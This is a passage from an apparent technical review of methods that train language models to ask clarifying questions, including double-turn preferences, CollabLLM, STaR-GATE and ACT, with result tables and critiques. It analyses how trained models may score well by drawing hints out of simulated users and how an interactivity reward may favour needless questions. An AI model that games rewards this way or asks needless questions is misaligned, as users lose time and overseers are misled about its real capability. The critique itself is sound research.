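| The same, then DPO with double-turn preferences, scored by likelihood | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| The same, then DPO with double-turn preferences, scored by matching answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

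Training on double-turn preferences with matching answers gave the highest scores for all three models, 4.4 to 5.6 points above the single-turn reward model. The models that ask get several chances to give an expected answer, one per user, but this can't explain their lead over direct answers. When the researchers let the direct model give as many answers as there were users, its scores barely changed (21.4, 24.7 and 21.4).

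The likelihood version also simulates the next turn. It scores a question by how probable the expected answers become after the users reply, whether or not the model would give them. With Llama 2 it did worse than the single-turn reward model, so looking one turn ahead isn't enough if the scoring method is poor.

Even the best of these models failed to give about two in three users the answer they wanted. The models are small and answer from memory, so many of those failures probably come from missing knowledge, which a clarifying question can't fix.

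### Was it the timing?

The single-turn reward model was Starling. Zhu, Frick and colleagues say in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* that they trained it on GPT-4's rankings of replies, and that it probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer responses and certain formats. Its scores therefore approximate one AI judge's preferences and are weak evidence of what human judges prefer. It also ranked questions only against other questions.

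Zhang and colleagues conclude that useful clarifying questions are hard to identify from single-turn judgments. That fits the Llama 3 results, where Starling, a judge that saw only the question, lowered the overall score. The Llama 2 results fit much less well. On ambiguous questions, Starling raised Llama 2's score from 21.6 to 25.7, and double-turn preferences raised it to 28.2, so Starling produced more than 60% of the gain from double-turn preferences. The share was about 40% with Gemma and almost zero with Llama 3. Some improvement isn't very surprising, since a judge can see that "Which queen do you mean?" is a better question than "Can you say more?" without waiting for the reply.

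The two methods also differ in more than when they judge a question. The double-turn score uses the dataset's correct answers, which Starling doesn't have. The double-turn models were also trained on nearly the same measure used to test them, which would give them an advantage even if looking ahead were useless. A fairer baseline would be a single-turn judge that is given the list of correct answers and predicts, without a simulated reply, whether a question would distinguish between them. If training on that judge's scores worked equally well, the improvement would have come from knowing the answers.

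### Gains where there was nothing to clarify

If double-turn training teaches a model to resolve ambiguity, it should help most on ambiguous questions. The results show nearly the opposite.

| Questions | Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Direct answers | 25.4 | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| Unambiguous | Single-turn reward model | 31.0 | 36.2 | 33.9 |
| Unambiguous | Double-turn preferences | 38.3 | 42.9 | 40.7 |
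| Ambiguous | Direct answers | 16.8 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Ambiguous | Single-turn reward model | 25.7 | 26.7 | 25.7 |
| Ambiguous | Double-turn preferences | 28.2 | 31.7 | 28.6 |

The double-turn models beat the single-turn ones by about 7 points on unambiguous questions and by 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues see the larger gain on unambiguous questions as an added benefit, and write that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. A less favorable explanation is that the simulated user knows the answer and reveals part of it.

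The paper prints five unambiguous questions that the Llama 2 model answered correctly after asking a clarifying question, and in at least three of them the simulated user's reply contains a hint. One question is when the *Sea of Monsters* film came out. The model asks whether the user means the film released in 2013 or the one released in 2022, though there was no 2022 film, and the user says 2013. The model then answers 7 August 2013, whereas the direct model had said March 2010. The test discards replies that contain the whole expected answer, but "2013" is only part of it. Another question is who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014. The model asks the user which individual or organisation won it, and the user replies "The individuals who won", which reveals that there was more than one winner. The model then names both Kailash Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai, while the direct model had named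 only Satyarthi.

A real user who doesn't know who won the prize couldn't have given that hint, and would wonder why the assistant was asking.

The training data makes this problem more likely. Only about 10% of the questions in the set used for DPO have more than one recorded answer, so the rest would have had a single simulated user and no disagreement to resolve. For these, a clarifying question scores 1 if it leads to that user's answer and 0 if it doesn't. One way to score 1 is to draw out a hint, so training would favour clarifying questions that do this.

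Hints may not explain the whole gain. In another printed example, the user asks when a video game episode was released, the model asks which platform, and the user says all platforms. That reply contains no obvious clue, but the model then gives the right date and the direct model doesn't. Some "unambiguous" questions may also have readings that AmbigQA's workers missed. But the paper prints only successes, and no examples in which a needless question turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the examples can't show how often a question helped by luck.

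Later studies have limited what the simulated user can reveal. Li and colleagues show the simulator the user's fully worded question instead of the answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) uses a stricter test on conversations about financial tables. Its simulator gives the recorded reply only if the model's question means the same as one in the dataset, and otherwise returns "irrelevant". This leaves little room for hints, but it also rejects sensible questions that have no match in the dataset.

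Under those conditions, SFT alone taught Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 to ask on about 70% of ambiguous turns, but after asking, they reached the right final answer only 28% and 18% of the time, respectively. Su and Healey conclude that answering after the clarification is now the bottleneck, though they acknowledge that some of those failures must come from asking about the wrong detail. Asking about the wrong detail and failing to use the clarification both lower s, the post-clarification accuracy in the rule for when to ask.

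### When the model could choose

The asking models described so far ask a question every time, which users wouldn't want from a chat assistant. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another version that could either ask or answer. To test whether it chose well when to ask, they compared it with a version that asked equally often but at random.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns (1 = never asks, 2 = always asks) | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
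| F1 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Gain in F1 over asking at random | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Choices that match human ambiguity labels | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.3% |
| The same, asking at random | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% |

With 1,960 questions, luck can move these percentages by about 2 points. The Llama 2 result is therefore no evidence that the model could tell which questions people consider ambiguous, and the other two results suggest only a slight ability to do so. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes the method as training a model to ask targeted questions only when necessary, but a gain of at most 1 point over random choice falls well short of that aim.

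Picking at random between a model that always asks and one that never asks would have scored higher than the model that could choose whether to ask. For Llama 2, the two specialised models scored 32.8 and 21.1. If 56% of queries were randomly assigned to the model that always asks and the rest to the other, the expected score would be 0.56 × 32.8 + 0.44 × 21.1, or about 27.7, with the same number of turns. The same calculation gives about 31.5 for Llama 3 and 28.9 for Gemma. The model that could choose scored 2 to 4 points lower in every case, so it must have asked worse questions or given worse answers than the specialised models.

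Having one small model do several jobs may be part of the reason. In a separate test, the researchers merged the model that always asks with the one that answers after the user's reply. The score fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2, from 36.5 to 34.6 for Llama 3 and from 33.9 to 31.4 for Gemma. Chat assistants normally use one model for all these jobs too, but it is far larger.

But human labels may be the wrong test of these choices. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes the ambiguity in a question from the ambiguity that a particular model can act on. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both answers should ask which film the user means, but a model that knows only one has nothing to gain from asking, even though the question is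 just as ambiguous.

Double-turn scoring already works this way. Suppose there are two simulated users, each asking about a different film. A model that knows the answer for both films satisfies one user by answering immediately and both by asking which film they mean, so it learns to ask. If it knows the answer for only one film, it satisfies one user either way, and it learns to answer because ties are broken in favor of answering. If it knows neither, both options score zero and it again learns to answer. Tang and colleagues would have the model abstain in that case, but the double-turn method doesn't include that option.

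Another comparison in the paper supports this view. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on the human labels to decide when Llama 2 should ask. It matched the labels 59.0% of the time, against 53.7% for the double-turn model, but led to slightly worse answers (an F1 of 23.9 against 24.3). They also measured how well each system recognised when it should answer directly, meaning that the question was unambiguous and the system's own direct answer was right. The double-turn model scored 61.9%, against 57.7% for the separate model and 55.4% for random choice. The 3% improvement in judgment reported in the abstract presumably refers to this measure, because the separate model matched the human labels better than the double-turn model did with two of the three base models.

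The method seems to teach a model something about when it is likely to be wrong, but very little about when the user is unclear. The one-user queries would have this effect, because no question can beat a correct direct answer, while any question that leads to the correct answer beats a wrong one.

Some of the SFT data also confuses a model's uncertainty with ambiguity in the question. For "who won the red army or the white army", Llama 2's sampled answers included both armies. GPT-4 turned them into two readings and asked whether the user meant the Russian Civil War or a specific battle. But the Red Army won the war, and the two answers seem more likely to reflect Llama 2's uncertainty about the history than a user's interest in a specific battle. Even so, after double-turn training, Llama 2 scored 28.3 when it had learned from its own sampled answers and 25.9 when it had learned from the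 answers people found. The difference was smaller for Llama 3 (1.5 points) and Gemma (0.6 points), which learned from Llama 2's answers instead of their own.

### Short answers and a single question

The experiments cover only factual questions with answers of a few words, and the model may ask only once. If a user's reply is vague or reveals a second ambiguity, the model has to answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation and add that listing several answers might sometimes be better than asking. A model trained with their method can't learn to do that, because a reply with both gallon figures wouldn't exactly match either expected answer and would score zero.

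They say the method is easy to adapt to other tasks if several people supply the output they want and there is a way to score the result. Both are much harder to get for a cover letter. No two people want exactly the same letter, and the user may ask for changes after reading a draft. Judging a question by one further turn would miss those later changes, so CollabLLM, another training method, simulates more of the conversation.

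## How does CollabLLM reward a reply for the conversation it leads to?

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by simulating several turns of the conversation that might follow it. *Building the Future of Collaborative AI* (Wu and Galley, 2025) illustrates the problem of guessing with a story from the journalist Casey Newton, who asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, for help buying groceries. Operator didn't ask where Newton lived or which shop to use, and started looking for milk in Des Moines, Iowa. Like Zhang and colleagues, Wu and Galley suspect that RLHF penalises clarifying questions.

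### The score

In CollabLLM the user has a goal, g, that the assistant can't see, such as a particular article or a working piece of code. The multiturn-aware reward for a reply is the average value of the conversations that could follow it:

MR(m | h, g) = E_f [ R(h, m, f | g) ].

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, f is one possible continuation and R is the score for the whole conversation. E_f is the average over all possible continuations, weighted by how likely each one is. Nobody can list every continuation, so the method estimates the average from three simulated ones, each at most w further turns long. Wu and colleagues set w to 2.

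The score for a conversation has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

Task success compares the latest solution in the conversation with a reference, for example by checking whether the code passes its tests. The reward then subtracts a penalty for the text the user has to read and write. The penalty per token, λ, is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths, so a 100-token exchange subtracts 0.01 or 0.05. The penalty is capped at 1, which it reaches at 10,000 tokens for documents and 2,000 for the other tasks. For interactivity, another language model scores how engaged the assistant seems, from 0 to 1.

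The token penalty works roughly like c, the penalty for asking in the earlier rule. It also applies to answers, so an assistant that guesses wrong and writes a long, useless draft loses points for the draft's length too.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its prompt for the document task includes the article that the user would be happy with and instructions to keep early requests vague to save effort, such as "Please generate an essay on climate change" without the desired length or references. It should also make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and supply details when the assistant asks. It ends the conversation once it is satisfied or decides that the assistant can't help further.

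### From scores to a trained model

To build the training data, GPT-4o writes several replies to the simulated user's first message. The method ranks these replies by multiturn-aware reward and adds the best one to the conversation, along with the next user message from one of that reply's simulated continuations. It then does the same for each later turn. Applied to 500 problems for each of three tasks, this method produced between 2,303 and 2,627 turns per task.

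Wu and colleagues used the data to train four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The SFT version imitates the best replies, and the offline DPO version learns from pairs of higher- and lower-ranked replies. The other two versions learn from new simulations in which the model being trained writes the replies. The PPO version starts from the SFT version and uses the reward directly as a score, while the online DPO version starts from the offline DPO version and uses the scores to form new pairs of replies. No step needs human judgments or a separately trained reward model.

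### A function that splits text into words

In the paper's main example, a user wants a Python function that tokenizes a text file, or splits it into words. The user names a library, NLTK, but gives few other details. One reply immediately provides code that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user requested. The simulated user objects later, but the final code is still wrong.

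The other reply asks which version of NLTK the user has, which of its tokenizers to use and whether the function should handle errors. It also states the assumption that the punctuation should stay. The simulated user doesn't know the version but chooses the basic word tokenizer and simple error handling. The resulting code passes all its tests.

Wu and colleagues scored the two replies in several ways. A helpfulness judge that saw only the reply preferred the immediate code, which looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the reply that asked questions contained no code. Adding the length penalty and the interactivity score put the questions slightly ahead. The multiturn-aware reward put them far ahead, especially with windows of two or three turns.

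Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the model writes code immediately and only one of the three continuations ends with a working function. If these conversations average 800 tokens and the judge gives 0.5 for interactivity, the reward is 0.33 − 0.40 + 0.5 = 0.43. If the model asks questions first and all three continuations succeed, with an average of 600 tokens and an interactivity score of 1, the reward is 1 − 0.30 + 1 = 1.70. Asking questions would earn a higher reward even without the interactivity scores, 0.70 compared with −0.07.

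However, the example is less convincing as a case for asking, because the final function does little more than the literal request. It opens the file, splits the text into words and reports an error if the file is missing. The code written without asking first failed because it added steps that nobody wanted. Without them, it might have passed too. The question about the version was also useless, since the user couldn't answer it and the final code doesn't depend on it. It still got the same credit as the useful questions, because the reward applies to the whole reply.

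### Three simulated tasks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 100 articles from the blogging site Medium, 600 coding problems and 200 hard maths problems. For the articles, they measured BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases and is 100 for an exact copy. They compared CollabLLM with the original Llama model, called "Base", and with "Proactive Base", the same model given a long prompt to ask specific clarifying questions, offer suggestions and be brief.

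The table shows the online DPO version, which the paper uses for its headline gains.

| Task and measure | Base | Proactive Base | CollabLLM | Change from Proactive Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | +5% |
| Code: problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% | +18% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% | +32% |
| Documents: tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | −8% |
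| Code: tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 | −13% |
| Maths: tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 | −18% |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | +48% |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 | +54% |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 | +30% |

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 18.5% in task performance, but the absolute gains are only 2 to 4 points. In maths, a 32% improvement means 33 correct answers out of 200 instead of 25. In coding, the gain is 78 solved problems out of 600 instead of 66. Chance alone could easily produce either difference. All four trained versions beat Proactive Base on all three tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but they share training data and so aren't independent tests.

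The 46.3% average gain in interactivity reported in CollabLLM's abstract is slightly too high, because the 36.4% gain for maths is measured against Base instead of the better baseline. Correcting this lowers the average to about 44%. More importantly, interactivity is part of the reward, so the gain mainly shows that training worked as intended and is not separate evidence that users got more useful conversations.

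Wu and colleagues also tested whether looking ahead mattered by training models on the document task with three rewards that judge a reply immediately, and with multiturn-aware rewards for windows of one, two and three turns. They report that looking ahead improved document quality, length and interactivity, and they chose two turns as a compromise between performance and the computation that simulation requires. But all six BLEU scores in their chart lie between 36.5 and 37.3, which, with only 100 articles, is very little evidence that looking ahead produced better documents. Interactivity varied more, from 0.54 to 0.70, as did length, from about 1,840 to 2,190 tokens.

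### People writing with CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues also had 201 crowdworkers each write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without telling them which. Each worker had at least eight exchanges, rated the interaction after every three, and rated the finished document and the whole experience at the end, on a scale from 1 to 10.

According to the abstract, CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. This figure appears to be the difference in percentage points between the 56.9% of CollabLLM users who gave their document a 9 or a 10 and the 39.3% of Base users who did. These percentages are consistent with 33 of 58 people and 24 of 61. If the assistants were equally good, a gap of that size would still arise by chance roughly one time in 20.

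The average ratings improved much less. Microsoft's blog post *CollabLLM* says CollabLLM beat the best baseline by 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction. CollabLLM averaged 8.50 for document quality, so that improvement was about 1.4%.

CollabLLM users also took 129 seconds less on average than users of Base, the faster baseline. In the paper, this is a 10.4% saving, so the average must have fallen from about 21 minutes to 18 or 19. CollabLLM saved 15.6% compared with Proactive Base, which took the longest. Since everyone needed at least eight exchanges, much of the saving probably came from faster exchanges, perhaps because the messages were shorter or the questions were easier to answer.

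One user liked CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", but another complained that it asked for information they had already given. A Proactive Base user said that it "asked me the same questions over and over", while Base users complained that the assistant simply agreed with them. Wu and colleagues add that CollabLLM could seem bland and that its writing took extra effort to personalise.

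The study's rules favoured an assistant that asks questions. Before the chat, participants had to write answers to at least six questions about their document. They were then told to share these notes gradually and to answer the assistant's questions. In ordinary use, a person with such notes could paste them into the first message, making most of the questions unnecessary. The rating scale's description of a "good" interaction also mentioned useful follow-up questions, which may have prompted participants to give credit for them.

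### Questions about a story

Abg-CoQA is a dataset of questions about short texts, each labelled ambiguous or clear. In one text, a child visits the zoo with two grandparents, goes home, eats dinner and hears a bedtime story. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is labelled ambiguous because it could mean leaving the zoo or the grandparents leaving the child. The text never describes the grandparents leaving, so most readers would probably answer "home" without noticing the second meaning.

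Wu and colleagues gave these questions to the version of CollabLLM trained only on coding, so the test shows whether its habit of asking carries over to a very different task.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answered clear questions directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| Base | 16.3% | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 72.3% |

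The habit of asking carried over, and CollabLLM's odds of asking were 2.9 times as high for ambiguous questions as for clear ones, compared with 1.8 times for Base. The ratio was higher still for GPT-4o, at 4.0, but it rarely asked about either kind.

The paper describes CollabLLM as keeping a high accuracy on clear requests, but it asks almost three times as many needless questions as Base. How much this matters depends on how many requests are ambiguous. If 10 in 100 were, then at these rates CollabLLM would ask a clarifying question for about 5 of those 10 and about 25 of the 90 clear ones, while Base would ask for about 2 and 9. The paper's main summary measure weights ambiguous and clear requests equally, as if half of all requests were ambiguous. On that measure, CollabLLM scores 62.6% and GPT-4o 55.5%. On macro F1, which also takes into account how many of the model's questions were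 needed, GPT-4o is slightly ahead, at 56.6% to 55.1%.

Some of CollabLLM's extra questions might also come from its instructions. The paper's appendix includes a system prompt that describes an assistant that "always asks for clarification" when a message is unclear. If CollabLLM received this prompt in the test and Base did not, the comparison would overstate the effect of training.

### The reward for seeming engaged

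Wu and Galley say that asking isn't always better than answering, and they expect a model to learn when to do each from the multiturn-aware reward. Task success and the token penalty help with this. But the interactivity score can reward unnecessary questions, because they may make an assistant seem more engaged.

The interactivity score can make a needless question earn a higher reward than a direct answer. In another example with invented numbers, a coding request is clear enough for the assistant to get right immediately. The direct answer leads to a correct solution, 400 tokens of text and an interactivity score of 0.5, so its reward is 1 − 0.20 + 0.5 = 1.30. If the assistant first asks a needless question, the conversation grows by 100 tokens, but the judge may give it an interactivity score of 1, for a reward of 1 − 0.25 + 1 = 1.75. Without the interactivity score, the direct answer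 would score higher, at 0.80 to 0.75.

Whether this happens depends on the judge. Its instructions reserve the top score for an assistant that is very engaging and "asks all relevant questions", so a careful judge could ignore an irrelevant question. But the judge rates interactivity separately from accuracy, and its instructions include no penalty for an unnecessary question. Gaps as large as the one in this example were probably unusual for documents, since the chosen replies in the training data had an average score of 0.312 and the rejected ones 0.246.

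The token penalty may offer little protection. In maths it stops growing at 2,000 tokens, and the test conversations averaged more than that for every model. Once a simulated conversation reaches that cap, another question adds nothing to the penalty. The example settings in verl's *Recipe* (2025), an open-source version that Wu helped to build, weaken the penalty further. They weight accuracy and interactivity equally and subtract only 0.0001 per token in maths, a fifth of the original rate.

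None of the six rewards the paper compares keeps the simulated continuations but removes the interactivity score. Testing one that does would be the most useful experiment to add. If the model then asked fewer questions when requests were clear but roughly as many when they were ambiguous, the interactivity score would be the likely cause of the needless questions.

Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, tested a replacement in film recommendation. They warn that an assistant's message can look interactive without revealing much about what the user likes. In their method, the model writes several lists of recommendations before and after the user responds to a message. The message earns a higher reward the more the response lowers the entropy of the recommendations, which is high when they are spread over many films and low when they concentrate on a few.

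The two measures can differ a lot. For one request for a comedy, two replies had interactivity scores of 0.9 and 0.8, but one reduced entropy by 1.73 bits and the other by 0.73. Bai and colleagues relabelled the same pairs of replies with their own reward and trained a small Llama model on them with DPO. On the larger of their two datasets, simulated users got a film they wanted in 31.6% of conversations when the reward covered one turn and 32.8% when it covered the whole conversation, compared with 30.0% for CollabLLM's reward. The gains on the smaller dataset were within the variation between runs. Rewarding information gained therefore seems a little better than rewarding engagement, but CollabLLM's reward also improved on the untrained model, whose success rate on the larger dataset was 25.4%.

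*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) makes a related criticism, that CollabLLM relies on surface patterns of behaviour and leaves its reasons for asking hidden. The multiturn-aware reward does score a question by its consequences, but the model doesn't run the simulations after training, so it has to recognise from the conversation alone when a question is likely to help. That may be hard if asking helped in most of its training conversations.

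### When a model plays the user

The simulator makes such conversations common. It is instructed to leave details out of its first requests, has the information to supply them, and answers when asked. An assistant that trains with this simulated user will see few complete requests and few people who can't or won't answer. This could explain the needless questions in the Abg-CoQA test even if the interactivity score had no effect.

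Real users often don't know what they want until they see a draft. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates such users. Each simulated user starts with a broad preference, such as wanting a personal essay in a "unique tone", and gradually discovers the rest. A general question such as "What kind of tone?" gets a vague answer, but a question that names a specific option, or a draft that is too emotional, can help the user realise that they want something more restrained.

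CollabLLM did worse in this setting than models trained with the new simulator. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to ask clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The result partly reflects their decision to design users who can't answer general questions. But when they tested their own models with 75 people on writing tasks, satisfaction was also higher and completion times were shorter than with the baselines. For this kind of request, the chance of success after asking, s, may be no higher than p, while a rough draft gives the user something to react to.

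Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the simulated user's behavior matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. The reward was a judge's rating of the whole conversation, so the experiment tests the role-playing simulator but not CollabLLM's full reward.

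They then ran a study with 283 people, adapted from CollabLLM's. Each participant wrote a document while comparing replies from two of the assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, which is not a detectable difference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing user.

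The first assistant had done much better in conversations with the role-playing user, where training raised its score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure with real people to the role-playing user being too cooperative and predictable. Giving that user varied personalities, such as an impatient one, helped on a benchmark of real requests but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model to play the user brought no significant gain, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

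This is a serious warning about gains measured only with simulated users, including those in CollabLLM's three tasks. It doesn't contradict CollabLLM's study with people, which found small average gains with a different assistant and reward. The uncertainty range around the 50.6% also extends to 54.9%, so a small benefit is still possible.

The newer study may undervalue an assistant that had learned to ask good questions, because participants chose between two replies at every turn, before seeing what either would lead to. The conversation then continued from the reply they chose. CollabLLM's participants rated one assistant over a whole conversation, which is a fairer way to judge a question but a less sensitive way to compare two assistants.

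Later work changes both the simulated user and the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains the simulated user to rate each assistant turn from its own point of view as well as to write messages. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) learns a separate reward for each turn. In one maths-tutoring conversation, the first reply consistently got the highest reward after the early stages of training. The method's developers interpret this as a sign of how important it is to resolve ambiguity early.

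## What other training methods teach a model when and what to ask?

Double-turn preferences and CollabLLM both judge a question by how a simulated conversation turns out. But a conversation can turn out badly because the assistant asked when it should have answered, asked about the wrong detail, or misused the user's reply. Since 2024, researchers have tried more specific training signals, most of which correct only some of these mistakes.

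### Does the reply make a good answer more likely?

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, reward questions that make an ideal answer more probable. They paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with descriptions of invented people. For each of the 25,500 pairs, GPT-4 read both and wrote an ideal answer for that person. Training then repeats a cycle:

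1. The assistant, Mistral 7B Instruct, sees only the request and asks a simulated user one to three questions. It does this ten times for each training pair.
2. The original Mistral model calculates how probable the ideal answer is after each conversation, and the method keeps the best conversation.
3. The current assistant writes its own answer at the end of that conversation.
4. SFT trains the original model to produce the questions and the answer, but not the user's replies.

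After two cycles, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. Better questions seem to explain only part of this. In another test, the original model wrote both answers, one from its own conversation and one from the trained model's. The answers based on the trained model's conversations won only 57% of comparisons after two cycles and 50% after three. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to write better answers from the user's replies. When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and its win rate fell.

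The ideal answers are also an odd target because they can include details that matter little to the user's request. One invented user, Zara, is an astrophysicist who finds sailing calming and has been receiving mysterious letters. GPT-4's ideal advice for her job interview mentions both the sailing and the letters, so a question about her hobbies could score well even though it does little for the interview.

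STaR-GATE can't teach a model when to ask, because every training conversation contains at least one question. The model doesn't decide when to stop asking either, since STaR-GATE fixes the length of each conversation in advance.

### Does the reply reveal something hidden?

A simpler approach is to hide a piece of information and reward the questions that bring it out. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, did this with trivia questions that require several facts. In one example, the model had to work out whether Arthur Conan Doyle or the novelist Penelope Lively was born first, but it was given only Doyle's birth date. Llama 3 8B asked for Doyle's date anyway, while the trained version, Alexpaca, asked for Lively's.

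To train Alexpaca, the researchers had Llama write up to 40 questions for each problem, stopping when one drew out the deleted fact. They then fine-tuned Llama on 500 of these successful questions. Deleting the fact had lowered accuracy, and they measured how much of that loss the reply to the model's question restored. Training raised this share from 27% to 37%, while a program that repeated the original trivia question restored 23%. On a smaller test, questions written by one of the researchers restored 84%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o's and 39% for Alexpaca's. Alexpaca drew out the deleted fact more often than GPT-4o, but its questions improved the final answer less often (72 times against 80), because the researchers had chosen its training questions for drawing out the fact, not for improving the answer.

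*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to professional writing, where no single answer is correct. Its tasks come from 266 experts in 25 fields. The assistant sees the aim of a document and the facts to use, but not the expert's procedure or the required format. It may ask a simulated user up to five questions, and GPT-4o then writes the document. A question scores 1 if answering it would draw on at least one sentence hidden from the assistant, and 0 otherwise.

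After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on this reward with PPO, documents based on its questions met 65% of the requirements on a checklist, compared with 50% before training and 51% when GPT-4o asked the questions. SFT on invented conversations didn't help, with a score of 46%.

The reward is crude, however. A broad question that touches on one hidden sentence earns as much as a precise one. As the formula is written, the list of hidden sentences doesn't shrink when the user reveals them, so a repeated question would earn the same point again. In one example, a teacher requests a maths plan for seven-year-olds, and the trained model asks, "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to the pupils during class. That is close to what the teacher wanted the assistant to work out. The simulated user can answer because it has the expert's procedure in front of it, but many real users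 would find the question exasperating.

Three people with graduate-level backgrounds compared 30 pairs of outputs from this model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of cases and o3-mini's in 20%. For outlines of the final document, the figures were 50% and 22%. (The abstract's "42% and 28%" are the differences between wins and losses.) But the judges were told to favour inspiring questions over ones that clarify details, and they didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

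### Comparing a question with an answer

A model can learn when to ask only if its training includes requests that need no question. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), a method that requires conversations in which each request is already labeled ambiguous or clear. For an ambiguous request, the preferred reply is the clarifying question from the dataset, and Gemini Ultra writes a direct answer as the rejected reply. For a clear request, the answer is preferred, and Gemini writes an unnecessary question as the rejected reply.

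During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it asks about a clear request or answers an ambiguous one, that reply becomes the rejected example. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange then becomes the preferred example if the answer is good, or the rejected example if it is bad. DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

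The main test used PACIFIC, a set of conversations about companies' financial tables. In one, the user asks for a firm's total liabilities, and the table lists $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018. A model trained with SFT answered $909. The ACT model asked which year, learned that the user meant 2018, and gave the right figure.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. In the table, the middle column scores how well each version chose between asking and answering, with equal weight on both. The last column scores final answers after a question. Higher scores are better, and all versions learned from 50 conversations.

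| Training | Choice to ask or answer | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT without the model's own replies | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated continuations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulating the rest of the conversation improved the choice of whether to ask by less than a point, but improved the answers after a question by about seven. So the model learned when to ask mainly from the labels, and the simulation helped it ask something useful or make better use of the reply. With 250 conversations, ACT's lead over SFT shrank to about 3 points for the choice and 5 for the answers.

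This experiment also bears on whether preference training suppresses questions. The starting model, Zephyr 7B, is Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat and DPO on UltraFeedback, the two datasets Shaikh and colleagues used when they saw follow-up questions decline. After 50 conversations of ACT, Zephyr scored 82.2 on choosing whether to ask, and plain Mistral scored 75.7. If that training had destroyed the ability to ask, Zephyr should have been harder to teach than Mistral. Zephyr's earlier SFT probably helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference training. Still, if preference training does discourage questions, a few dozen labelled conversations seem enough to reverse the effect, at least within one kind of task.

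How well a model learns when to ask depends heavily on the kind of ambiguity. In a database task where the researchers created the ambiguity systematically, both SFT and ACT chose correctly between asking and answering at least 97% of the time after training on 100 conversations. On Abg-CoQA, the set of short texts that includes the zoo visit, ACT scored only 51 to 53 on that choice, while a model that never asked would score about 47.

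Chen and colleagues say their biggest limitation is treating the dataset's labels as objective. A reply that gave the liabilities for both years would serve most users well, but ACT would count it as wrong because the labeled action is to ask a question.

### A checklist of missing details

Zhao and colleagues' training method gives a question the most credit if it covers every item on a checklist of missing details. For the patient with chest pain, the model therefore scores highest if its first question covers the age, the medical history, when the pain began and the ECG findings. That saves turns, but it gives the user a lot to answer in one message.

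Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and medical questions, with a larger Qwen model as both the simulated user and the judge. They tested it on AskMind, the part of their AskBench benchmark made up of 400 exam questions with details removed. Accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. The model had obtained every missing detail before answering in 68% of its answers, up from 21%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57% of the questions correctly but obtained all the details in only 12% of cases, so these two measures are less closely linked than they seem. Evidently, many of the "missing" details weren't needed, or a strong model could infer them. If a detail matters only when it would change the answer, some of these requests weren't underspecified.

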